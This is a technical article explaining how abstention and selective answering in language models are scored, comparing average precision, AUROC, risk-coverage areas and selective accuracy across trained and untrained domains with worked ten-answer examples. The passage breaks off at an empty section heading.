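# Average precision, AUC and accuracy as measures of abstention in language models on trained and untrained domains

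## How a model that can abstain is scored

A language model that answers every question will get some wrong, often as fluently as it gets others right. One remedy is abstention, in which the model, or the system around it, declines to answer when the answer is likely to be wrong. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao et al., 2024), a survey of the field, lists three grounds for abstaining: the question has no good answer, the model does not know the answer, or a reply would conflict with human values. Accuracy on answered questions, average precision (AP) and the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) mostly concern the second ground, what the model knows. A good score means, roughly, that the system separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

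Researchers usually use questions from some subject areas to train a model to abstain, then test it on questions from other areas, because users will also ask about subjects outside the training data. On the new subjects, which model ranks best can depend on whether the measure is average precision, AUC or accuracy. Explaining how this happens requires exact definitions, because several of the names in use refer to more than one quantity.

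### Two ways to abstain

The simplest way for a model to abstain is to write "I don't know", or something similar, instead of an answer. A model may also write that it cannot answer and then guess anyway, which Wen and colleagues classify as partial abstention. Experimenters therefore need keyword rules, a second model or human readers to decide which replies count as abstentions.

The other way to abstain is to compare a confidence score with a threshold. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) use this method in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*. Their model answers every question and outputs a confidence *c* with each answer. The system returns the answer if *c* is at least the threshold γ and abstains otherwise, so raising γ makes it answer fewer questions.

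A refusal in words splits the test set once, into answered and unanswered questions. Unless experimenters force an answer, they can't tell whether the model would have been right on the questions it refused. If the model instead answers every question and gives a confidence score, experimenters can rank the answers by confidence and measure the results at every threshold. AP and AUROC require this ranking. *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023), which presents a method for fine-tuning models to express uncertainty, therefore uses two measures. For models that can only answer or refuse, it reports accuracy on the questions the model answered. For models that give an answer and then their certainty, it reports AP.

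In both forms, the model should abstain when its own answer would be wrong. Kamath and colleagues distinguish this from spotting unanswerable questions, where the supplied passage does not contain the answer and no reader could find it there. The model may need to abstain on a question that a person would find easy.

### Where confidence scores come from

The confidence score that takes the least computation comes from the model's token probabilities. A language model writes in tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to each. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) used a classifier's highest output probability as its confidence. The same method works for a multiple-choice question, where the score is the probability of the chosen letter. For a longer answer, the natural score is the product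 of the token probabilities, which shrinks as the answer grows, so many methods adjust for length.

A second source of confidence scores is agreement among samples. The experimenter asks the model the same question many times, with some randomness in the output, and counts how often the answers agree. Semantic entropy, a well-known version, groups the answers by meaning, so that "10 cents" and "$0.10" count as the same answer, and then computes the entropy of the groups, −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is the share of samples in each group. Higher entropy means lower confidence. Ten samples with the same meaning have an entropy of 0, while ten split evenly between two meanings have an entropy of ln 2, about 0.69. The drawback is that the model must generate a full answer for every sample.

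Researchers can also train a predictor of whether an answer is right. One kind is a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's hidden states (the vectors it computes internally while processing text). Other predictors don't use hidden states. Kamath and colleagues trained a random forest on seven features: the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the five highest output probabilities. Trained predictors learn from labelled examples of right and wrong answers, which come from particular domains. In *STEP*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) cite sensitivity to a change of task domain as a reason to avoid trained probes. They instead cut off the model's written reasoning after each step and measure how probable the final answer is at that point.

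Finally, the model can state its confidence. After the model answers, *R-Tuning* asks it whether it is sure, measures the probability that it continues with "sure" or "unsure", and combines this with the probability of the answer itself. Wen and colleagues review several studies in which models tended to overstate their confidence when they put it into words.

*Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Liu and Zhu, 2026) orders uncertainty estimation methods by how much text the model must write first. They range from methods that need many complete answers to those that need no answer, in which a small separate model predicts the uncertainty from the prompt alone. AP and AUROC can be computed from any of these scores.

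### What counts as a new domain

In-domain test questions come from the subject areas or datasets used to fine-tune the model for abstention or to fit its confidence estimator. Out-of-domain questions come from other subject areas or datasets. Pretraining data, which covers nearly every subject for a large model, does not count, so a question about law can be out-of-domain for a model that was pretrained on a lot of legal text.

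Papers differ in how they separate trained from untrained domains. The narrowest split divides a single dataset. For one set of experiments, Zhang and colleagues trained on questions from the first half of the subject areas in MMLU, a multiple-choice test across 57 academic subjects, and treated the remaining areas as out-of-domain. They split ParaRel, a dataset of factual questions, in the same way. Such a split changes the subject, but the format of the questions and how they were collected stay much the same.

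More often, the trained and untrained domains are separate datasets. Kamath and colleagues trained a model on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, and treated questions from five other datasets as out-of-domain. These datasets differ from SQuAD in their passages (news or web snippets, for example), the style of their questions and how questions and passages were paired. Half of each test set still came from SQuAD, so the main results don't measure performance on new data alone. Zhu and colleagues transferred an estimator between a conversational dataset, a news dataset and one built from clinical records.

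The line between trained and untrained domains can also separate types of task, such as multiple-choice questions from free-text answers. In a further experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained on five datasets together and tested on a sixth, HaluEval, as the out-of-domain case. Two of the five training sets used the same open question-and-answer format as HaluEval, so the dataset was new but the format was not. Two papers that both report "out-of-domain" results may therefore differ greatly in how much their test data differs from their training data.

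Models answer a fair share of out-of-domain questions correctly, so a system that abstained on all of them would be too conservative, as Kamath and colleagues point out.

### The measures, with ten answers worked by hand

The model answers all *N* test questions, and its answers are ranked from most to least confident. The label *y*ᵢ is 1 if the answer at rank *i* is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and *K* is the number of correct answers. Base accuracy is *K*/*N*, the share of questions the model gets right when it answers all of them.

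Now set the threshold so that the system accepts the top *k* answers and abstains on the rest. Three quantities describe the result:

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{k}{N},\qquad P(k)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}y_i,\qquad R(k)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{k}y_i$$

When correct answers are the positives, *P*(*k*) is precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct. Papers also call this selective accuracy. *R*(*k*) is recall, the share of all correct answers that the system accepts. Recall equals coverage times selective accuracy, divided by base accuracy.

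Selective accuracy means little without coverage because, as *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* (2023) notes, any system can reach a zero error rate by always abstaining. One way to combine the two is to set a target accuracy in advance and report the largest coverage that meets it.

The summary measures combine all the thresholds into one number. AP averages the precision over the ranks at which correct answers appear:

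$$\text{AP}=\sum_{k=1}^{N}\bigl[R(k)-R(k-1)\bigr]P(k)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k:\,y_k=1}P(k)$$

Recall rises only at correct answers, so the second sum leaves out the ranks of wrong answers. Wrong answers still affect AP, because each one lowers the precision at every correct answer ranked below it. AP estimates the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC, or AUPR), and papers often use the names interchangeably. The formula in *R-Tuning*, probably because of a misprint, multiplies each rise in recall by the precision one rank earlier, which is undefined for the first rank.

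AUROC compares pairs. Take every pair made of one correct and one wrong answer, and count the share in which the correct answer has the higher confidence score *s*:

$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{1}{K(N-K)}\sum_{i\ \text{correct}}\ \sum_{j\ \text{wrong}}\mathbf{1}[s_i>s_j]$$

The area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUC, is the share of pairs of one correct and one wrong answer in which the correct answer has the higher score, with ties counted as half. The curve plots the share of correct answers accepted against the share of wrong answers accepted as the threshold falls. Random scores give an AUC of about 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

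The risk-coverage curve plots the error rate on accepted answers, 1 − *P*(*k*), against coverage. The area under it, AURC, is the average of those error rates over all *k*, and lower is better.

Suppose a model answers ten questions and its correct answers are ranked 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10. Its base accuracy is 5/10, or 0.50.

| Rank | Answer | Coverage | Precision (selective accuracy) | Recall | Error rate |
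|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| 2 | correct | 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| 3 | correct | 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| 4 | correct | 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| 5 | wrong | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 6 | wrong | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| 7 | wrong | 0.7 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| 8 | wrong | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 9 | wrong | 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
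| 10 | correct | 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

AP is the mean precision at the ranks of the five correct answers, (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5)/5 = 0.90. AUROC is the fraction of the 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of a correct and a wrong answer in which the correct one ranks higher. The top four answers are correct and outrank all five wrong ones, while the correct answer at rank 10 outranks none, so AUROC is 20/25 = 0.80. A threshold just below rank 4 gives 100% selective accuracy at 40% coverage, and one just below rank 8 gives 50% at 80% coverage, the same accuracy as answering everything. The largest coverage that keeps accuracy at 80% or more is 50%.

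The ten error rates average 0.25, which is the AURC. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) instead joins the points of the curve with straight lines and measures the area beneath them, which gives 0.23 for these ten answers. With thousands of questions, the two methods give almost the same result.

The same list of answers therefore scores 0.90, 0.80 and 0.50 on the three measures, and all three scores are correct. The measures depend on different features of the list, so they may rank two lists differently.

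### What "AUC" refers to

Most papers that write "AUC" without qualification mean AUROC, but Kamath and colleagues mean the area under the risk-coverage curve, in percent, so lower is better. Using the model's highest output probability as the confidence score gives 20.54, and their trained predictor improves this to 18.47. A reader who mistook these for AUROC values would think both methods far worse than guessing and rank them in the wrong order. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (2022) also uses "AUC" for the area under the risk-coverage curve, and for the area under a curve of calibration error against coverage.

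AURC also differs from AUROC in that a perfect ranking does not give a perfect score. The area stays above zero because the system has to accept the model's mistakes at full coverage. For the question-answering model of Kamath and colleagues, the best possible value was 9.64. In the ten-answer list, moving the last correct answer up to rank 5 would make the order perfect but still leave an AURC of 0.18.

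Some researchers plot accuracy instead of error, so a larger area is better. Zhu and colleagues report this area as AURAC. Wen and colleagues list it as AUACC, alongside the area under the risk-coverage curve, which they call AURCC. When both areas are averaged over the same thresholds, the accuracy area is one minus the error area, which gives 0.75 for the ten answers.

### Which answers count as positives

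Precision and recall need a positive class, which for abstention can be either the correct answers or the errors. An experimenter can measure how well high confidence identifies correct answers or how well low confidence identifies errors. AUROC is the same for both. Hendrycks and Gimpel prove this in one line: if *S* is the score of a correct answer and *E* the score of an error, then P(*S* > *E*) = P(−*E* > −*S*), so reversing the scores and swapping the classes leaves AUROC unchanged.

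AP does change when we read the ten-answer list from the bottom up and count errors as positives. The correct answer from rank 10 now comes first, and the five errors follow at positions 2 to 6, where precision is 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and 5/6. These average 0.71, so AP falls from 0.90 to 0.71.

Half the answers in that list are right and half are wrong, so the gap between the two AP values is small. In most tests one class is much larger, and the AP of a random ordering is roughly the share of positives. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore printed the random baseline next to each value. For a classifier of film reviews that was right 88% of the time, AP was 97% with correct answers as positives (random baseline 88%) and 36% with errors as positives (baseline 12%). Recent language models show a similar difference. Yu and colleagues tested the open model Qwen2.5-7B on school science questions, about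 88% of which it answered correctly. Their recommended confidence score had an AP of 95.5% for correct answers and 37.0% for errors. Its AUROC was 78.4% whichever class was treated as positive.

Whether correct answers or errors count as positives can also change which method ranks higher. On a reading-comprehension test with the same model, Yu and colleagues compared their score, which uses the probability of the final answer at each reasoning step, with a cruder one that only counts the steps at which that answer was the most probable. Their score did slightly better with correct answers as positives (97.5% to 97.2%) but worse with errors as positives (46.5% to 49.8%).

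Either errors or correct answers can be treated as the positives, and there is a case for each. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022), which deals with image classifiers, observes that test data usually contain many correct predictions and few mistakes. Treating errors as positives avoids the bias this causes. Treating correct answers as positives, as *R-Tuning* does, is better suited to measuring how trustworthy the accepted answers are. The argument from rare mistakes also weakens on a hard new domain, where the model may be wrong more often than right. Readers cannot assume that a paper uses the same version throughout. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026), a survey, defines positives as correct answers in its account of the metrics but uses incorrect answers as positives in its own experiment.

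Papers on verbal refusals use precision and recall in another way, counting the refusals themselves as the positives. In the definitions that Wen and colleagues collect, abstention precision is the share of the model's refusals that were justified. Abstention recall is the share of questions the model refused, among those it either answered wrongly or rightly refused.

### Ranking and calibration

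AP and AUROC depend only on the order of the scores, whereas calibration depends on their values. Scores are calibrated if answers with a score of 0.8 are right 80% of the time, and likewise for every other score. Expected calibration error, the usual measure, sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by the number of answers in it. A model can rank its answers well without being calibrated, and the reverse. If a model gave all ten answers in the worked example a score of 0.5, its calibration error would be zero, but its AUROC would be 0.5, the value for guessing. Liang and colleagues make the same point about any constant score equal to the model's accuracy. The film-review classifier of Hendrycks and Gimpel, by contrast, was badly overconfident, giving an average probability of 74% to the reviews it got wrong, but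 still reached an AUROC of 82%. The terms can be confusing, because *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* describes AUROC as a measure of "relative" calibration. Of the 146 papers in the survey by Liang and colleagues that test uncertainty scores against correctness, 81 report ranking measures only. Yet a deployed system abstains at a fixed threshold, and if every score were halved, AP and AUROC would not change, but a threshold of 0.6 would reject every answer.

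## What the mathematics shows about average precision, AUROC and accuracy

Suppose models A and B answer the same ten questions as the model already scored, which we will call model C. Model A gets seven right, at ranks 1, 2, 4, 5, 7, 9 and 10 when its answers are sorted by confidence. Model B gets two right, at ranks 1 and 3.

For model A, the precisions at the seven correct answers are 1, 1, 3/4, 4/5, 5/7, 6/9 and 7/10, so AP is their mean, 0.804. The wrong answers at ranks 3, 6 and 8 have two, four and five correct answers above them, so the correct answer ranks higher in 11 of the 21 pairs and AUROC is 0.524. For model B, AP is the mean of 1 and 2/3, or 0.833. The correct answer ranks higher in 15 of the 16 pairs, all except the wrong answer at rank 2 and the correct one at rank 3, so AUROC is 0.938.

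| Model | Correct answers at ranks | Base accuracy | AP | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 4, 5, 7, 9, 10 | 0.70 | 0.804 | 0.524 |
| B | 1, 3 | 0.20 | 0.833 | 0.938 |
| C | 1, 2, 3, 4, 10 | 0.50 | 0.900 | 0.800 |

Model A has the highest accuracy, C the highest AP and B the highest AUROC. The best model depends on the use. If the system has to answer every question, A is the right choice, even though its confidence scores rank its right answers above its wrong ones hardly better than chance. If the system returns only its four most confident answers, C gets all four right, A gets three and B gets two. Model B is usually wrong, but its scores separate its right answers from its wrong ones almost perfectly, so a researcher looking for a way to estimate confidence would start with B.

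Base accuracy depends only on how many answers are correct, and AUROC depends only on how the correct and wrong answers are ordered. AP depends on both and gives more weight to the top of the ranking.

### How base accuracy affects average precision

Random confidence scores give an AUROC of about 0.5 whatever the base accuracy, π. But they give an AP of about π, because the answers above any threshold are a random sample of all the answers.

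In a short list, a random ranking scores somewhat above π. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, give the smallest case. With one correct and one wrong answer, the two possible orders have AP values of 1 and 0.5, which average 0.75 at a base accuracy of 0.5. The excess arises because every correct answer counts itself in its own precision. For *N* answers, the exact average over all random orders is

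$$\mathbb{E}[\text{AP}_{\text{random}}]=\pi+(1-\pi)\,\frac{H_N-1}{N-1},\qquad H_N=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1N$$

Chance-level AP is 0.76 for model A, 0.37 for B and 0.61 for C. Models A and B have similar AP values, but A's is only 0.04 above chance, while B's is 0.46 above. With a thousand questions, chance-level AP exceeds π, the proportion of positives, by less than 0.01, so π is a good enough baseline for most test sets.

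Base accuracy also sets a minimum for AP. In the worst possible ranking, every wrong answer comes before every correct one, yet precision still climbs as the correct answers arrive at the bottom. Boyd, Santos Costa and colleagues (2012) derive the resulting minimum in *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation*:

$$\text{AP}_{\min}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{i}{i+(N-K)}$$

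The lowest AP that any ordering of the answers could give is 0.53 for model A and 0.16 for model B. The lowest possible AUROC is zero for both.

Baygin and colleagues isolated the effect by drawing 100 scores for positive cases from a normal distribution with mean 1.5 and 100 scores for negative cases from one with mean 0. They made a second test set by repeating each negative score 99 times, which cut the share of positives from 50% to 1% but left the distribution of scores within each class unchanged. AUROC was 0.866 on both sets, because the repetition multiplies the number of positive-negative pairs and the number of correctly ordered pairs by the same factor. AP fell from 0.884 to 0.354. A random ranking of the balanced set has an average AP of 0.512, which is higher than the AP of the informative scores on the second set.

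Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019) point out in *Master your Metrics with Calibration* that this dependence is desirable in some applications, since the share of positives is part of what makes a dataset hard. But it also makes changes in AP difficult to interpret. In their example, the area under a fraud detection system's precision-recall curve fell over time, while the share of fraudulent transactions fell too. The area alone could not show whether the system had become worse at recognising fraud. A fall in AP on a new domain is ambiguous in the same way whenever the model also gets fewer of the new questions right.

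### Mistakes at the top of the ranking

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, derive a pair of formulas that put the two measures side by side. Pick a correct answer at random and let *t* be its confidence score. Let FPR(*t*), the false positive rate, be the share of all wrong answers that score above *t*, and let cov(*t*) be the coverage when the threshold is *t*. Their Theorem 1 states:

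$$\text{AUROC}=1-\mathbb{E}_t\bigl[\text{FPR}(t)\bigr]$$

$$\text{AUPRC}=1-(1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}_t\!\left[\frac{\text{FPR}(t)}{\text{cov}(t)}\right]$$

The proof has two steps. First, recall rises only at correct answers, by the same amount each time, so averaging over recall is the same as averaging over correct answers. AUROC is therefore one minus the average false positive rate over correct answers, and AUPRC is the average precision over them. Second, precision is one minus the share of accepted answers that are wrong, and by Bayes' rule that share is (1 − π) × FPR/cov.

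AUROC and AUPRC both equal 1 minus a penalty for every wrong answer ranked above a correct one. For AUROC, the penalty is the average false positive rate. For AUPRC, the false positive rate is multiplied by 1 − π, where π is base accuracy, and divided by coverage before averaging. A given false positive rate therefore lowers AUPRC more near the top of the ranking, where coverage is small.

In the ten-answer lists, Model B's one misplaced answer is a wrong answer at rank 2. It affects only the correct answer at rank 3, where the false positive rate is 1/8 and coverage is 0.3. Averaged over B's two correct answers, the loss is 0.06 in AUROC and 0.8 × (0.125/0.3)/2 = 0.17 in AP. Model C has a correct answer at rank 10, below all five of its wrong answers, where the false positive rate and coverage are both 1. C therefore loses 0.20 in AUROC but only 0.5 × 1/5 = 0.10 in AP.

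Theorem 2 concerns the smallest possible improvement to a ranking, which is swapping a wrong answer with a correct one ranked immediately below it. McDermott and colleagues call such a pair a "mistake". The theorem states that every such swap raises AUROC by the same amount, but raises AUPRC more when the pair has higher scores. Beam (2023), in *Resolving power*, gives the AUROC gain as 1/(*K*(*N* − *K*)), or one divided by the number of pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, because a swap puts exactly one such pair in the right order.

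The gain in AP is also easy to work out. Suppose the wrong answer is at rank *k*, the correct one at rank *k* + 1, and *c* correct answers rank above both. The swap raises precision at the moved answer from (*c* + 1)/(*k* + 1) to (*c* + 1)/*k* and leaves it unchanged at every other correct answer. AP therefore rises by

$$\frac{c+1}{K\,k\,(k+1)}$$

Model A has three mistakes of this kind. Swapping ranks 3 and 4 adds 0.036 to AP, swapping ranks 6 and 7 adds 0.017, and swapping ranks 8 and 9 adds 0.012. Each swap adds 1/21, or 0.048, to AUROC.

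The AP half of Theorem 2 is slightly too strong as stated. In a list of eight answers with the correct ones at ranks 5, 6 and 8, swapping the answers at ranks 4 and 5 raises AP from 0.303 to 0.319, but swapping those at ranks 7 and 8 raises it to 0.321. The proof holds coverage fixed, but a swap also moves the correct answer up a rank. Such exceptions require precision to rise steeply down the list, which doesn't happen with most useful confidence scores. It happens here because the four most confident answers are all wrong.

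Whether the extra weight at the top is an advantage depends on which errors do more harm. In abstention, a false positive is a wrong answer that the system returns, and a false negative is a right answer that it withholds. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC for comparing models before a use has been chosen, or when false negatives are worse. They recommend AUPRC when false positives are much worse, as in choosing a few candidate molecules for expensive drug experiments. A system that answers only the questions it is most confident about and passes the rest to a person is similar to the drug example. A researcher who wants to know whether uncertainty estimates generalise usually has no particular threshold in mind, and by the same reasoning should prefer AUROC.

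The paper mainly disputes the belief that AUPRC is the better measure whenever positives are rare. McDermott and colleagues found 424 papers that make this claim, 167 of them without a citation. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) also rejects the usual argument for this claim. AUPRC tends to be lower than AUROC when positives are rare because the two "look at different things", so the gap does not show that AUROC overestimates performance.

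Beam's simulations compare how well AUROC and AUPRC distinguish two models of similar quality, given the noise from a limited test set. AUROC usually does better, but AUPRC does better when the models are already good and positives are rare. Positives are also rare when a model gets few questions right on a hard new domain, although its confidence scores may not be good enough for this exception to apply.

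Another theorem by McDermott and colleagues covers test sets with two groups. If positives are rare enough in one group and the model's scores are calibrated there, the mistake whose correction most improves AUPRC will almost certainly be in the other group. This matters for any test that pools two domains.

### When the two measures must agree

When two models give the same number of correct answers and the same number of wrong ones, AP and AUROC can't rank them in opposite orders if one model's ROC curve is never below the other's. *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves* (Davis and Goadrich, 2006) proves that, for a fixed number of positives and negatives, one ROC curve is never below another if and only if the same is true of the precision-recall curves. At the same recall, both models have accepted the same number of correct answers, and the one with the higher ROC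 curve has accepted no more wrong answers, so its precision is at least as high. A curve that is never lower can't have a smaller area, so that model's AUROC and AP are both at least as high as the other's.

AUROC and AP can disagree about which of two models is better if the models' curves cross. For example, model D gets five of the ten questions right, like model C, but its correct answers are at ranks 1, 3, 4, 5 and 6. Its AUROC is 21/25 = 0.84, better than C's 0.80, but its AP is 0.81, worse than C's 0.90. The base accuracies are equal, so the disagreement comes entirely from where the mistakes are ranked, and D has one at rank 2. C is more accurate if the system accepts four answers (100% against 75%), but D is more accurate if it accepts six (83% against 67%).

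Davis and Goadrich construct a much more extreme case with 20 positives and 2,000 negatives. One ranking puts over half the positives near the top and has an AUROC of 0.813 and an AUPRC of 0.514. The other has a higher AUROC, 0.875, but an AUPRC of 0.038.

*Spatial Aggregation of ROC and Precision-Recall Curves* (2026) calls dominance the only objective way to rank ROC curves. One curve dominates another if it lies on or above it throughout. When curves cross, the better model depends on which thresholds matter. Any average over all thresholds implies a weight for each one, and AUROC and AP weight them differently.

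The theorem of Davis and Goadrich requires both curves to have the same number of positives, but two language models rarely get the same number of questions right. When the numbers differ, equal recall no longer means equal numbers of correct answers, and a model can have a higher ROC curve but lower precision.

### A reversal at fixed thresholds

Experimenters often report only the selective accuracy at one threshold. Let TPR, the true positive rate, be another name for a model's recall at that threshold, and let FPR be its false positive rate there, as in Theorem 1. Out of *N* questions, the model gets π*N* right and accepts TPR × π*N* of those answers. It gets (1 − π)*N* wrong and accepts FPR × (1 − π)*N* of those. Precision, or selective accuracy, is then

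$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}}{\pi\,\text{TPR}+(1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}$$

Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, derives the same relation using the ratio of positives to negatives instead of π. It is easiest to use in terms of odds:

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}}=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{\text{TPR}}{\text{FPR}}$$

The odds that an accepted answer is right equal the odds that an answer is right before any are rejected, multiplied by TPR/FPR. Base accuracy affects only the odds before rejection, while the confidence scores and the threshold affect only TPR/FPR.

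Now take two models, X and Y, whose base accuracy is 0.6 on the domain they were trained on. Model X accepts 80% of its correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Model Y accepts 70% and 35%, so it separates right from wrong less well in both respects. On a new domain these rates stay the same, but X's base accuracy falls to 0.3 and Y's to 0.5. Per 1,000 questions, the results are:

| Model and domain | Base accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Selective accuracy |
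|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, in-domain | 0.6 | 480 | 120 | 0.80 |
| Y, in-domain | 0.6 | 420 | 140 | 0.75 |
| X, out-of-domain | 0.3 | 240 | 210 | 0.53 |
| Y, out-of-domain | 0.5 | 350 | 175 | 0.67 |

Model X leads 0.80 to 0.75 in-domain but trails 0.53 to 0.67 out-of-domain. Its confidence scores work equally well on both domains and better than Y's, with a TPR/FPR of 2.67 against 2 for Y. Only the share of questions each model gets right differs between domains. When Y's base accuracy is 0.5, X falls behind if its own is below 0.43.

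Y is still the better choice for someone who needs answers on the new domain, because it answers more of the questions (52.5% against 45%) and gets a larger share of its answers right. This does not show that Y's uncertainty estimates generalise better than X's. The formula holds at every threshold, so a change in base accuracy can reverse a comparison of AP in the same way.

Selective accuracy also depends on the threshold, so it can differ between models that rank their answers equally well. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) points out that two classifiers can have identical ROC and precision-recall curves and still differ in accuracy.

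### Correcting average precision for base accuracy

The simplest correction subtracts the random baseline from AP and divides by the largest possible improvement on it:

$$\text{rescaled AP}=\frac{\text{AP}-\pi}{1-\pi}$$

After rescaling, model A scores 0.35, B 0.79 and C 0.80. A perfect ranking scores 1. A random ranking averages (*H*<sub>*N*</sub> − 1)/(*N* − 1), which is 0.21 for ten answers and less than 0.01 for a thousand. This baseline no longer depends on base accuracy. The rescaling also shows that model A's AP of 0.804 came mostly from getting seven questions right.

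For rankings between random and perfect, however, the rescaled score still changes with base accuracy. The two test sets of Baygin and colleagues have the same score distributions within each class, yet the rescaled score is 0.77 on one and 0.35 on the other. It also gives extra weight to the top of the ranking, so model C still scores higher than model D, 0.80 to 0.62.

Boyd and colleagues also object that the lowest possible score still depends on the share of positives and that scores can be negative. They prefer to subtract the minimum AP and divide by one minus that minimum, so that the worst ranking always scores 0 and the best scores 1. Random orderings then no longer share a baseline, averaging 0.50 for model A's answers and 0.26 for model B's. Subtracting π seems more useful for comparing confidence scores across domains, where the first thing to establish is whether they beat chance.

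Siblini and colleagues recompute precision at every threshold by replacing π, the share of positives, with a reference value π₀ and keeping TPR and FPR as measured. With π₀ = 0.5, model X scores 0.73 and model Y scores 0.67 on both domains, so the reversal disappears. For the ten-answer lists, the same recomputation gives an AP of 0.94 for model B, 0.90 for C and 0.67 for A. B overtakes C, which shows that C had been ahead because of its higher base accuracy.

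The result depends on the reference value, though. With π₀ = 0.2, C again scores higher than B, 0.840 to 0.833, because their ROC curves cross and a lower reference penalises early mistakes more. Siblini and colleagues advise setting π₀ close to the real share of positives, which preserves the character of the original measure. A comparison of several models on several domains has no single real share, so experimenters have to choose a value for π₀ and state it.

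How often the choice of measure changes which model ranks first depends on the data. Siblini and colleagues evaluated 30 models on each of 614 classification datasets and compared how the measures ranked them. Across all the datasets, most of which were fairly balanced, even the two measures that agreed least had an average rank correlation of 0.81. On the four datasets with less than 1% positives, many measures disagreed about the best model. These figures probably understate how much the choice of measure matters for abstention, because all 30 models were tested on the same positives and negatives, whereas each language model has its own right and wrong answers.

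Another approach replaces precision with "precision gain", (precision − π)/((1 − π) × precision). Williams shows that this equals 1 − FPR/TPR, so it does not depend on base accuracy. Precision gain is 0.625 for model X and 0.5 for model Y on both domains. The full method plots it against a similar transformation of recall, which still depends on π. *meval* (2025), which presents a statistical toolbox for analysing model performance, adds that the area under this curve is often ill-defined when the sample is small and positives are rare.

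### When AUROC changes too

AUROC is unaffected by base accuracy only if the score distributions of correct and wrong answers both stay the same. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls a change in only the class proportions "prior shift". Every correction that keeps TPR and FPR fixed also assumes prior shift. Under "covariate shift", the inputs change, and the distributions within each class may change with them. Questions on a new subject are new inputs, so a model may not be as confident in its right answers, or as hesitant in its wrong ones, as it was on the old subject.

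Webb and Ting (2005), in *On the Application of ROC Analysis to Predict Classification Performance*, argued that ROC analysis can't be expected to predict performance accurately under new class proportions if the classes contain causally relevant subclasses whose frequencies vary at different rates. Wrong answers are plausibly such a class, since some are hesitant guesses and others are misconceptions that the model repeats with high confidence. Suppose a correct answer outranks a hesitant guess 90% of the time but a misconception only 50% of the time. If misconceptions make up a fifth of the errors in-domain, AUROC is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. If they make up three fifths of the errors on a new domain, it is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.66. AUROC can fall this way even if base accuracy stays the same and the scores separate correct answers from each kind of error as well as before.

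Fawcett and Flach (2005) replied in *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis* that Webb and Ting's concerns apply mainly to one of two general types of domain. They expect ROC analysis to hold when class proportions change in the other type, which includes some interesting real cases. The concerns do seem to apply to abstention, because Webb and Ting list attributes on which the classes causally depend as a source of trouble, and whether a model answers correctly depends heavily on the subject and difficulty of the question.

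A fall in AUROC on a new domain is still more informative than a fall in AP. Apart from sampling noise, lower base accuracy alone can't cause a fall in AUROC, so the distribution of scores for the right answers, the wrong answers or both must have changed. The confidence estimator may have stopped working, or it may work as well as before on each kind of error while the mix of errors has changed. An experimenter has to examine the errors to find out which happened.

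## Whether average precision and AUROC can compare two different models

AUROC compares each of a model's right answers with each of its wrong ones. A second model gets different questions right, so its AUROC comes from a different set of pairs. Since 2019 researchers have disputed whether two models' AUROCs are comparable. The dispute began over image classifiers, but the arguments apply to any two language models that give different answers.

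### Each model has its own errors to detect

*Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues, 2020) concludes that AUROC and AUPR can describe how well one model's confidence identifies its errors, but can't directly compare two models. Detecting errors is a classification task with two classes, right and wrong, and the model's own predictions determine which inputs belong to which. Every model therefore "induces its own binary classification problem".

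One model may have a higher AUROC than another because its confidence scores are better or because its mistakes are easier to detect. For example, a model that failed only on garbled questions would get a high AUROC from almost any confidence score.

The objection doesn't apply when several methods score the same answers from the same model, such as token probabilities and a probe on one unchanged language model, because the right and wrong answers are then the same for every method. It does apply when a model fine-tuned to abstain is compared with the original, because fine-tuning usually changes some of the model's answers.

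Ashukha and colleagues also exempt out-of-domain detection, where the confidence score has to separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, because the labels come from the data and are the same for every model. But a model can be right about an unfamiliar input and wrong about a familiar one, so *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) objects to using this task as a substitute for detecting errors. The task rewards a method for accepting familiar inputs even when the classifier gets them wrong.

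### Models made worse on purpose

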